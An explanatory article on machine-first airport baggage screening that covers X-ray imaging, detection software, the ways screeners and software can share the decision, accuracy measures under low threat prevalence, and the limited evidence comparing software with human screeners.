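# Airport baggage screening with the machine first and the human second: accuracy, training data and automation complacency

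## How a bag is screened and how the decision can be shared

Airport baggage screening is the search of passengers' bags for explosives, weapons and other prohibited items before the bags reach an aircraft. The search usually starts with an X-ray image. At the cabin-bag checkpoint, a trained person called a screener has traditionally looked at every image and decided whether the bag may go through. Software can now analyse these images too. In machine-first screening, the software checks every image first, and the screener sees only those that raise an alarm. The other bags go through without anyone looking at their images. Airports have long screened hold baggage in much the same way, but the practice is new for cabin bags. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), a comparison of detection algorithms, still describes inspection as mainly human work.

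### From the belt to the search table

A passenger lays a backpack in a tray, the belt carries the tray into the scanner, and an image appears on a screener's monitor. Detection software, if the lane has it, analyses the image at about the same time and marks whatever set off an alarm. The screener can then "clear" or "reject" the bag, to use the terms in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

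Screeners often take only about six seconds to decide, though times and limits differ between airports and countries. They can tell almost at a glance that a nearly empty tray holds nothing suspicious, but they have to search the image of a crowded one carefully. A screener may reject a tray after finding something suspicious or, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, because they cannot rule out a prohibited item.

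A cleared backpack goes back to its owner, and a rejected one goes to secondary search. This is typically a search by hand together with explosive trace detection, a test for tiny residues of explosive (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). Secondary search takes staff, space and the passenger's time, so an airport cannot search every bag this way.

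The screener does not have to sit beside the scanner. Kuhn (2017), in *Centralised image processing*, describes checkpoints that put their X-ray images on a network, so each machine no longer has to be paired with one screener.

### What the X-ray image shows

An X-ray image shows how much of the beam got through each part of the bag. For a single material, the surviving intensity is $I = I_0 e^{-\mu x}$, where $I_0$ is the incoming intensity, $x$ is the thickness of the material, and $\mu$ is a coefficient that rises with the material's density and depends on its atoms. One reading gives only the product $\mu x$, so a thick piece of light material can look the same as a thin piece of a denser one.

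Scanners get round this by measuring at two X-ray energies. Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019) explain the principle in *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*. At the energies typical of baggage scanners, two processes weaken the beam: Compton scattering, in which X-ray photons bounce off electrons, and photoelectric absorption, in which atoms absorb the photons. The balance between them depends on the beam's energy and the material's atomic number (the number of protons in each atom, which is low for carbon and high for iron). Comparing the two readings therefore gives an estimate of the material's "effective atomic number", the atomic number that an imaginary single element would need to weaken the beam in the same way. This quantity has no single definition. Vahčič and colleagues cite a paper that found at least 11, and each scanner manufacturer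 calculates it by its own undisclosed method.

The scanner turns these estimates into artificial colours. In the standard scheme, materials with low atomic numbers, including food, fabric and most explosives, appear orange. Metals appear blue, and materials in between often appear green. Darker colours mean higher density, white means there is little or nothing there, and black means that no X-rays got through. The colours distinguish kinds of material but give very little indication of danger, since most orange and blue items are harmless.

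In a flat X-ray image, everything along the path of a ray lands on the same spot, so the objects in a full bag overlap and the screener has to work out where one ends and the next begins. Many scanners therefore take a second view at right angles to the first. CT (computed tomography) scanners take X-ray views from many angles, and a computer uses them to calculate cross-sections of the bag, which stack into a three-dimensional volume. Each small cell of that volume has its own density value, while a flat image has only a total for the whole path of each ray. The screener can turn the volume on the monitor or page through it slice by slice.

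Volume imaging also helps the software tell explosives from harmless materials. Cheung (2023), in *Changi Airport harnesses AI for smarter security screening*, mentions that CT lets passengers leave laptops in their bags. Donnelly and colleagues were cautious about how much the richer images help the screener, and thought that they alter the difficulty of the task without fundamentally changing the task itself.

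### Software for explosives and software for weapons

Two kinds of detection software work on these images. An EDS (explosives detection system) is a scanner whose software raises an alarm for possible explosives, based mainly on density and effective atomic number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires an EDS to detect explosive material above a specified quantity whatever its shape, position or orientation, and to raise an alarm when an item in the bag prevents the analysis. The output is only yes or no, so after an alarm somebody still has to find out what the material is.

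That approach does not suit knives, because a knife differs from a spanner in shape but is made of much the same steel. An automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) is software that flags items such as guns and knives in scanner images. It uses deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns what such objects look like from large numbers of example images.

The fullest public description of the products is the *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening. It covers ten makers, and essentially all of their systems detect guns, knives and other sharp objects. Most makers also mentioned gun parts, ammunition or tools, and some systems cover items such as power banks and large electronics. Analysis takes from about a tenth of a second to a few seconds, and CT images take slightly longer than 2D ones. The usual alarm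 is a coloured box around the object on the screener's monitor. Some systems add a sound, and most can show the item's category, but few display a confidence level by default.

In CASRA's summary, EDS relies on material and APIDS relies on shape. This is roughly right, but some makers describe a wider set of inputs. Bruno Faviero, co-founder of the algorithm developer Synapse Technology, writes in Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* that well-developed software uses shape, material and density together.

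An airport that wants its screeners to stop viewing every image needs both kinds of software, since neither detects the items the other is designed to find. European law accordingly accepts APIDS as a way of screening cabin bags only in combination with an EDS. On its product page *APIDS*, the manufacturer Smiths Detection likewise presents alarm-only viewing as possible once the software works alongside automatic explosives detection.

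### Four outcomes for one backpack

Suppose a screener checks a backpack that contains a prohibited knife. Rejecting the bag is a hit, and clearing it is a miss. If the same backpack comes through again without the knife, rejecting it is a false alarm and clearing it is a correct clearance.

Research papers usually call a correct clearance a "correct rejection". The term comes from signal detection theory, the general theory of telling signals from noise, and means that the observer has correctly rejected the idea that a signal is present. At a checkpoint, rejecting a bag means the opposite, stopping it, so a reader who moves between the research and the trade press can easily confuse the two usages.

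The same four outcomes apply to the software, the screener, and the two together, and the results can differ. If the software draws a box around the knife but the screener takes it for another false alarm and clears the bag, the software has a hit, but the screener and the combined system have missed. If the software raises no alarm but the screener spots the knife, the software has missed, but the combined system has a hit.

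The hit rate is the share of threat-containing bags that the software, the screener or both together flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that they flag. Prevalence is the share of all bags that contain a threat, and it is extremely low at real checkpoints. Most alarms are therefore false even when the software is very reliable, as *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) explains for explosives. The ways of sharing the decision differ largely in who deals with these false alarms.

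### Who looks at which image

In July 2025 China presented a working paper, *Research on and Application of Advanced Technological Means*, to the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The paper draws on laboratory tests and on pilot programs at ten Chinese airports. It sorts the current uses of image-recognition software around the world into three operating models.

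In "Assisted Image Analysis", or assisted viewing, the screener sees every image with the software's alarms marked on it and makes the decision. In "Quality Control", the software reviews images after the screener has decided, as a check on the human. If the review runs late, the bag may be gone, but the airport still learns what its screeners overlook. Only "Automated Image Analysis" puts the machine first. The software analyses every image and forwards the flagged ones to a screener, and the other bags go through without anyone looking at their images. This is alarm-only viewing, also called "image on alarm only".

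Hold baggage screening uses alarm-only viewing. Almost every suitcase passes through an explosives detection system (EDS), and a person looks at the image only if the EDS raises an alarm. That person can override the alarm. Otherwise, the suitcase goes to a physical or trace search, and then to a bomb-disposal team if doubts remain.

Two more arrangements are not on the Chinese list. Under automatic referral, a bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to secondary search, and no screener can cancel the alarm on screen. Screeners may still view the images of the other bags to look for items the software missed or was not designed to detect. Full automation combines automatic referral with unseen clearance. The software sends bags that trigger an alarm to search and releases the rest, so people are involved only at the search table.

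| Arrangement | Bag without a machine alarm | Bag with a machine alarm | Can a screener catch the machine's miss on screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted viewing | Screener views the image | Screener views the image and can cancel the alarm | Yes |
| Quality control | Screener's earlier decision stands | Image comes back for another look | Yes, in the first viewing |
| Alarm-only viewing | Goes through unseen | Screener views the image and can cancel the alarm | No |
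| Automatic referral | Screener views the image | Goes straight to secondary search | Yes |
| Full automation | Goes through unseen | Goes straight to secondary search | No |

If the software misses the knife in the backpack, a screener using assisted viewing may still see it, though a screener who has come to trust the software may look less carefully (automation complacency). Under alarm-only viewing, the screener never sees the image, so the screener's attention and training make no difference to that bag. If the software finds the knife, the screener can still wrongly dismiss the alarm under either assisted or alarm-only viewing. Automatic referral prevents that error but requires a physical search for every false alarm.

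Real systems also fall in between. Faviero describes a gradual path from assisted viewing to image on alarm only. In one intermediate stage, the software looks for certain items while the screener looks for the others. Faviero reports that one country used software to find cigarette lighters, which turned up in 10 per cent of bags, and saved its screeners several seconds per image. In a later stage, the software clears some bags if they are low in density and neither the explosives check nor the weapons check finds anything. Even in the final stage, the screener reviews bags for which the software's result is uncertain, and the rest go either to secondary search or straight through.

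European law combines arrangements too. It has allowed software to clear a bag since at least 2015, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* required either a screener or "auto clear software" to examine each image from an X-ray machine or an EDS. Under the 2023 amendment, a screener must view every image from plain X-ray equipment, while either a screener or APIDS, which replaces auto clear software, must examine each image from an EDS. An explosives alarm requires further screening by another method, although EDS equipment installed before July 2023 and working without APIDS is exempt unless the identity of an article is unclear. An APIDS alarm must be resolved to the screener's satisfaction, and makers told CASRA that airports mostly do this on screen or at the recheck station. The same lane can therefore use automatic referral for explosives and alarm-only viewing for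 knives.

A product does not enter service just because the regulation permits it. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the company's APIDS had won approval for alarm-only screening from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). The system is on ECAC's public list of tested equipment (ECAC, 2026), but "certification" overstates what happened. According to a note in ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and the national authority in each member state remains responsible for both.

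Studies use the term "automated decision" in different senses. Huegli and colleagues use it for automatic referral, in which alarmed bags go directly to secondary search and the screener cannot cancel the alarm. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) also compares an "automated decision" by the machine with alarms that the screener resolves on screen. Other studies use the term for software that clears bags and hides their images, so the screener has no chance to notice a miss. An experiment that favours "automated decision" in the sense of automatic referral is therefore not evidence that it is safe to clear bags without a screener seeing them.

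### The case for putting the machine first

Supporters of automation begin with the difficulty of the screener's job. China's paper to ICAO lists distraction at the checkpoint, mental fatigue from long repetitive work, pressure to decide quickly, prohibited items that are becoming more complex and harder to detect, and rapid growth in air transport. Faviero gives figures for some of these difficulties. Screeners have roughly 2.5 seconds to look at a bag's contents before the bag is fully in view, and the next bag may follow immediately. They search for dozens or even hundreds of kinds of item. Faviero cites work by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez for the claim that screeners' performance begins to decline after ten minutes. Some airports lost between 30 and 80 per cent of their screeners over five years.

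Faviero's company sold detection software, so readers may want to discount the figures somewhat. The underlying problems have better support. Donnelly and colleagues, who had no product to sell, also describe the pressure of long queues and review laboratory evidence relevant to the growing lists of items. People who search for two kinds of target at once are often slower or less accurate than people who search for one. In eye-tracking experiments, they also spend more time looking at objects that could be neither target.

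Software does not get tired or bored, and by Faviero's figure it can analyse an image in under 0.2 seconds. Its consistency is an advantage, but it also applies to errors, so an algorithm that fails to recognise an object in an image will fail on that image every time.

The manufacturers in the CASRA survey all planned systems that would not adapt while in operation. Hardly any bags contain a prohibited item, so a system that kept adjusting to daily traffic might drift towards never raising an alarm, because "no alarm" would almost always be the correct result. Live adaptation would also complicate certification, because the product in use would no longer be the one the authorities had tested. Manufacturers instead release improvements as new versions, after any recertification they need. The Chinese paper therefore goes too far when it credits recognition algorithms with "continuous self-learning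 capabilities" that let them adapt rapidly to new threats.

Fatigue and time pressure are reasons to give screeners help. Assisted viewing helps them but does not reduce the number of images they view. To reduce that number, an airport has to let some bags through without a screener seeing the images. Alarm-only viewing allows this, unlike every milder form of automation. Faviero estimates that screeners would need to view less than five per cent of bags at the final stage.

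Whether this saves money depends on the layout of the checkpoint. A screener who works a single lane and sees one image in twenty spends most of the shift waiting. According to Security World Market's *New technological advancements in luggage screening powered by AI*, an article on the Smiths Detection system, the operational savings require centralised screening, because a networked screener can take images from several lanes. Singapore's Changi Airport, which was testing APIDS in assisted viewing in 2023, expected wider use to speed up clearance by as much as 50 per cent and free staff for other work.

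All of this assumes that the software finds what it should, and buyers have had to rely heavily on what the makers tell them. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (EU Global Threats programme, March 2026) reported that many providers make great claims for their products and that independent verification had so far been difficult.

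## How detection accuracy is measured

The most familiar measure of accuracy is the percentage of decisions that are correct, counting both hits and correct clearances. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of deep learning in X-ray security imaging, lists it first among its measures. It is a poor measure for baggage because almost every bag is harmless, and a detector can be right about nearly all bags while missing the few that contain threats.

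*SIXray* (Miao, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,059,231 X-ray images from subway stations, of which only 8,929 contain a prohibited item. A program that cleared every image would be 99.2 per cent accurate while missing every prohibited item.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write $p$ for the prevalence, $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate. The share of correct decisions is then

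$$pH + (1-p)(1-F).$$

At a checkpoint, the share of bags that contain a threat, $p$, is close to zero, so the hit rate barely affects "percent correct". The result is roughly $1-F$, where $F$ is the false alarm rate, so it mostly measures how rarely the software flags harmless bags.

The overall percentage of correct responses can mislead even in the laboratory, where threats are much more common. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, a simulated explosives alarm marked 12 of the 16 bombs in a set of 384 images and raised 34 false alarms. It was correct on 90 per cent of the images, whereas an alarm that never went off would have been correct on 96 per cent. Automation researchers generally count 90 per cent as reliable, but this alarm missed one bomb in four.

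### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Hit rates and false alarm rates have to be reported together, because a screener can raise the hit rate just by rejecting more bags. A screener who rejects every bag has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100 per cent.

A neural network that detects knives gives each suspicious region of an image a confidence score, and the system raises an alarm only if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

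Signal detection theory describes the screener in the same way. An image gives the screener some amount of evidence that the bag holds a threat, and the screener rejects the bag if that evidence passes an internal threshold, called the criterion. Some harmless bags look more suspicious than some bags that hold threats, so no threshold separates the two completely.

Sterchi and colleagues shifted professional screeners' decision criterion by changing only their instructions. Thirty-one screeners judged 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks they decided as they would at work. In the others, they were to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour from the analysis. Among the other 21, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79 to 90 per cent,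 while the false alarm rate rose from 9 to 25 per cent. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often the screeners looked at the prohibited item, so they were probably deciding differently rather than searching better. The median time to correctly clear a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate (vertical axis) against its false alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Guessing produces the diagonal between them, and a better detector's curve bends further towards the top left. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along the same curve. Improving the curve requires better images, training or algorithms.

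Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen bag with a threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, the area covers every threshold, including many at which most passengers' bags would be searched by hand.

### Sensitivity, or d′

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", turns one pair of rates into a single number that is meant not to depend on the threshold:

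$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For a hit rate of 90 per cent, $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. For a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of about 2.56.

In this example, the evidence for a threat follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless bags and one for bags with threats. The distance between their means, called d′, is 2.56 standard deviations, and the threshold is exactly halfway between them. A detector that only guesses has a d′ of zero.

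If the bell curves really do have equal width, the same d′ of 2.56 covers very different ways of running a checkpoint:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 59% | 1% |
| Midway | 90% | 10% |
| Low | 99% | 41% |

For human screeners the assumption of equal width is doubtful. When Sterchi and colleagues told their screeners to be stricter, average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones, as if the instruction had made them worse at recognising threats. A likelier explanation is that some prohibited items are much easier to see than others, which makes the bell curve for threats wider than the one for harmless bags. An alternative measure allows for this:

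$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by the standard deviation for threats. With $s$ set to 0.6, as earlier studies suggested, the values hardly changed, at 2.03 and 2.08 for familiar items and 1.28 and 1.19 for unfamiliar ones. A second experiment, which used confidence ratings from 122 screeners, gave an estimate of $s$ closer to 0.5. The researchers recommend reporting $d_a$ with that value alongside d′ whenever a full ROC curve is not available.

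The choice matters most when someone uses results at one threshold to predict results at another. If the widths are equal, a screener with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms would have to reject about 41 per cent of harmless bags to reach 99 per cent hits. If $s$ is 0.6, the figure would be about 68 per cent.

### A million bags

Neither d′ nor the ROC curve takes account of prevalence, the share of bags that hold a threat, yet prevalence largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct. In a hypothetical example, a million bags, ten of which hold a threat, pass through a machine with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. On average, the machine would flag nine of the ten threats and about 100,000 harmless bags, so roughly one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

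| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 899,991 | 999,990 |
| Total | 100,008 | 899,992 | 1,000,000 |

The machine classifies exactly 90 per cent of these bags correctly. If it never raised an alarm, it would classify 99.999 per cent correctly, because only one bag in 100,000 contains a threat.

Nine of the 100,008 alarms are true, or about one in 11,000. A screener who views only alarmed images, at six seconds each, would see one true alarm in every 18 or 19 hours of continuous viewing, on average. European rules require a break after at most 20 minutes, so those hours would take more than fifty full sessions. A screener who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.991 per cent of the time but would miss all nine threats. Long runs of false alarms can make people more likely to dismiss alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf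 effect.

Under automatic referral, staff search all 99,999 bags that caused false alarms. If each search took three minutes, this would take about 5,000 hours.

The one missed threat is in one of the 899,992 bags without an alarm. Under alarm-only viewing, no screener looks at that bag's image. A screener using assisted viewing could still find the threat, but only by continuing to search images that almost never show one.

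The machine misses one in ten threats, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.9999 per cent of the cleared bags are harmless. That figure is high mainly because threats are rare, and 99.999 per cent of the bags were harmless before screening. The machine cuts the chance that a bag contains a threat from 10 in a million to about 1.1 in a million among the cleared bags.

For any prevalence, the share of alarms that are true is

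$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}.$$

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated an aid with exactly the rates used here, and so the same d′ of 2.56, but 30 per cent of the images contained a forbidden item. In every 100 images the aid raised 34 alarms, 27 of them true. A participant would soon learn that its alarms deserved attention, while a screener using the same aid in the million-bag example would learn that they did not. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 4.2 per cent of images contained explosives, and 12 of the 46 alarms were true. Even 4.2 per cent is thousands of times the share in the million-bag example, so people's reactions to alarms in a laboratory may not carry over to a checkpoint.

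If the airport raises the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent at the same d′, about 90,000 false alarms disappear. But the machine then finds about six of the ten threats instead of nine, and still only about one alarm in 1,700 is true.

### Bags, objects and mean average precision

All the rates so far are per bag. Most research on detection software measures accuracy per object, because a modern detector marks individual objects rather than classifying the bag as a whole. It draws boxes on an image, each with a category such as "knife" and a confidence score.

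To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. A box usually counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5 and the category is right. Recall, a hit rate per object, is the share of prohibited objects that get a correct box. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.

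As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The average precision (AP) for a category is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score in computer vision, is the mean of the APs over all categories. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for a hit rate.

*Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a detector drew two boxes on one hammer. The box around the whole hammer counted as correct. The box around the head alone counted as a false positive because it overlapped too little with the hand-drawn box, even though either detection would have been a good reason to stop the bag.

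The project, funded by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), used a scanner that takes two views of each bag. Scored one view at a time, the detector had an average precision (AP) of 0.786 for sharp objects. When the researchers counted an object as found in both views if the detector had found it in either, the AP rose to 0.935 with the same training and detector output. The second method is closer to checkpoint practice, where one good view is enough to stop a bag. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (2020), which used data from the same TSA contract, uses single images for simplicity but warns that multiple views have a sizable effect on detection rates.

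Counting false alarms per object rather than per bag can also make them look rarer than they are. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) divides the number of harmless objects that the software flags by the total number of harmless objects in the images. If this rate is 2 per cent and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a suitcase holding 20 harmless objects is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 per cent.

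The hit rate per bag can be higher or lower than the recall per object. If a bag holds two knives and the software finds one, recall is 50 per cent but the bag is a hit. If the software misses the only knife and draws a box on an umbrella, the bag still counts as a hit when any alarm on it is counted. That hit has some value if alarmed bags are automatically referred for a search, because somebody will open the bag. It has much less value if a screener looks at the box, sees an umbrella and clears the alarm.

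A detector can have a high mAP and still a bad miss rate, and one reason is that mAP averages over categories, which can hide a poor result in one of them. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues tested six detectors on PIDray, a dataset with twelve kinds of prohibited item. On the "easy" test images, which contain one such item each, a detector called Deformable DETR had a mAP of 0.861. Its AP was 0.988 for handcuffs and 0.987 for wrenches, but 0.578 for knives and 0.099 for guns. The score for guns means that no threshold let the detector find most of them without a large number of wrong boxes, not that it found 9.9 per cent of them. Surprisingly, the same detector scored 0.645 for guns on images of deliberately hidden items, so the low score may be partly due to the easy images or their labels.

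A mAP also covers the whole range of thresholds, but an airport has to run its software at a single threshold. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*, report a mAP of 0.94 on SIXray images with a recall of 0.88, which means the detector missed about one object in eight. In a separate test that only classified objects as threats or non-threats, it missed 110 of 1,807, or about one in sixteen. The preprint also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9998 for the same detector, which is hard to reconcile with a mAP of 0.94, so its figures are more useful as an illustration than as evidence of what such software can do.

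Precision also depends on the mix of images in the test. It falls as harmless images are added, for the same reason that most alarms in the million-bag example are false. Miao and colleagues trained and tested a standard network, ResNet50, on three versions of their data. Its mAP was 77 per cent with 10 harmless images for every threat image, 52 per cent with 100, and 34 per cent with 1,000. The last version also had far fewer threat images to learn from, so the ratio is not the only cause of the drop. This mAP is calculated by ranking whole images rather than boxes, so it is a different measure from the mAP that Isaac-Medina and colleagues report.

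The same detector can score differently on the same images depending on how closely its boxes must fit the objects. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* reports that the detector YOLOv8 had a mAP of 0.868 on OPIXray, a dataset of knives and scissors, when an overlap of 0.5 was enough, but 0.413 when averaged over stricter requirements of up to 0.95. The difference hardly matters to a screener who only needs to know where to look.

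Computer scientists designed mean average precision (mAP) to compare detectors on the same test, and it is useful for that. An airport that wants to have screeners stop viewing some images needs to know the hit rate per bag for each kind of item and the false alarm rate on ordinary passengers' bags, both at the threshold it will use.

### How many tests are enough

The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, since ordinary traffic supplies almost unlimited harmless bags. The TSA-related work used 500 images of real traffic from each of its two datasets. If 10 per cent of 500 images set off a false alarm, the true rate probably lies between about 7 and 13 per cent.

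Hit rates are hard to measure because real threats are so rare. If a million bags contained ten threats, and the airport somehow knew about all of them, it would still have only ten trials. A machine with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would find all ten about 35 per cent of the time and look perfect. Testers therefore have to stage many threats.

Suppose the software flags every one of $n$ staged threats. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-m)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

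$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a system that misses nothing in 30 trials could still have a miss rate of about 10 per cent. To support a claim of "below 1 per cent", a tester needs about 300 trials without a miss, or about 475 if there is one miss.

The trials also have to resemble the bags and items the claim covers. If 300 trials without a miss are spread evenly over ten kinds of item, each kind gets 30, which is enough to put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on its miss rate. The trials provide no bound for kinds of item that were not tested. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, screeners working normally found 79 per cent of the items they knew from training but only 58 per cent of new items from the same categories.

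A large number of test images can make an accuracy estimate seem more reliable than it is. Liang and colleagues collected 3,366 images of blunt weapons, but these showed only ten different objects. The team placed several threats in turn in the same bag and scanned each bag in several positions. This sensibly saved labour, but the resulting images are not independent trials. For estimating how well the software detects unfamiliar blunt weapons, the relevant $n$ is closer to ten than to 3,366, and ten detections without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the next weapon is a random draw from the same population, but someone trying to get a weapon on board does not choose it at random.

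## How machines compare with human screeners

In alarm-only viewing, software checks each bag first instead of a screener. Whether this raises or lowers an airport's detection rate depends on how many threats the software and the screener would each miss in the same bags. Airports and manufacturers have made claims about this, but very little public evidence compares the two directly.

### What a fair comparison needs

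A fair comparison requires the software and the screeners to judge the same images, because some bags are much harder than others. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, gave 80 certified screeners images of bags with the laptop either packed inside or scanned separately. Whether the laptop was inside had a large effect on how well the screeners detected threats, while showing five views instead of one had only a medium effect. Software tested on easy bags could therefore outscore screeners tested on hard ones without being any better at detecting threats.

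Screeners and software also need to be compared on the same list of items. Screeners are responsible for everything that is prohibited, including objects they have never seen, but the software detects only the categories it was trained on. A test limited to those categories can show that the software detects them well, but not that it could take over the screener's job.

Machines should be compared with working screeners, not with the untrained volunteers used in many visual search experiments. The screeners should have about as much time per image as they would at a checkpoint. Mendes and colleagues set no time limit, which is reasonable for comparing two displays but would favour the humans in a comparison with a machine.

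Threats should be rare in tests that compare machines with human screeners, because people miss more threats when they are rare. Software with a fixed threshold classifies each image separately, so its hit rate doesn't depend on how often threats appear.

Comparing the hit rates of screeners and software is fair only if their false alarm rates match. Suppose that screeners find 80 per cent of threats with a false alarm rate of 9 per cent, and software finds 85 per cent with a false alarm rate of 30 per cent. The software's d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes threats from harmless bags, is only 1.56, against 2.18 for the screeners. If the bell curves for threats and harmless bags have equal width, raising the software's threshold until it also flags 9 per cent of harmless bags would cut its hit rate to about 59 per cent.

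A test like this would be quite practical. If 1 per cent of images contain threats, a test with 300 threats needs 30,000 images, which take 50 hours to view at six seconds each. Fifty screeners could do that in an hour each, plus breaks. Each would see only about six threats, too few to measure individuals reliably, but the test would measure the group's hit rate, which is what an airport needs to know.

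### The claims from Changi and China

Changi Airport's operator made the best-known public claim in 2023, while testing an APIDS at one terminal. The Star's *Changi Airport trialling AI to improve security screening for carry-on luggage* reported that the operator found the system matched or outperformed human screeners at flagging some of the prohibited items it had learned to detect. The operator did not name those items and declined to give more details for security reasons.

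However, the operator named the false alarm rate as a key area for improvement if the system was to become "operationally viable". This weakens the claim considerably, because software can match a screener's hit rate just by having a low threshold and raising too many alarms, as in the example above. The operator also wanted to lengthen the list of items, so the software could not yet do the screener's whole job. The trial used assisted viewing, so the screeners could see the software's alarms. If the human results came from the same lanes, they were not independent of the software's results.

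China described broader trials in a paper for a regional aviation conference in October 2024, which ICAO published. The work included laboratory tests and trials at ten airports over two years, and covered dual-view X-ray and CT equipment, as well as cabin bags, hold bags and cargo. One stated aim was to compare the algorithms with screeners, but the paper reports only that performance "generally met the expectation" and that some of it was better than expected. It gives no hit rate, false alarm rate, item list or number of images, and does not define the expectation. The trials used assisted viewing and quality control, so they did not test alarm-only viewing.

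China's *Research and Application of Advanced Technical Means to Enhance Effectiveness* (2025), written for the 2026 conference, has no detection figures either. It describes the algorithms' detection performance and limitations as key barriers to changing how screening works, and says China is still developing a system for evaluating the algorithms. This suggests that the software had not clearly outperformed the screeners at the ten airports.

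Neither claim is evidence that the machines were worse. An outsider simply cannot tell, because neither the operator nor China has published the numbers.

### How many threats screeners find at work

The performance of human screeners is better documented. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of cabin baggage screening records from a European airport. The airport inserted stored images of threats into the images of 2.9 per cent of real bags, a method called threat image projection. This gave almost 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. The average hit rate was below 90 per cent for the first two and a half years and rose over the whole period. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport had to replace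 only some of them each year.

The same airport regularly ran covert tests, sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. In almost 1,200 of these tests, the item was in a bag. It was most often an imitation or real bomb built from components, a type the projection system also showed.

The checkpoint staff found 79 per cent of these items. The odds of finding an item in the tests that the airport's quality control team rated most difficult were about an eighth of those in the easiest tests. The team reviewed its ratings after it knew the outcome, so hindsight may account for part of that gap. The 79 per cent figure depends on this airport's mix of easy and hard tests.

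The study has two limits as a baseline for machines. The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosives detection and showed one or two flat views, so the results apply to unaided screeners using older images. The records also contain only hits and misses, so researchers cannot set software to the screeners' false alarm rate and compare hit rates.

Laboratory studies such as the one by Sterchi and colleagues do record false alarms, but threats were far more common in them than at a checkpoint. That study's hit rate for familiar items was also 79 per cent, but this is a coincidence because the items, images and threat prevalence were all different.

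Mendes and colleagues published only relative differences and effect sizes, saying that screeners' performance values are confidential.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of bags, and the miss rate rose from 20 per cent when half of the bags contained a target to 46 per cent when 2 per cent did.

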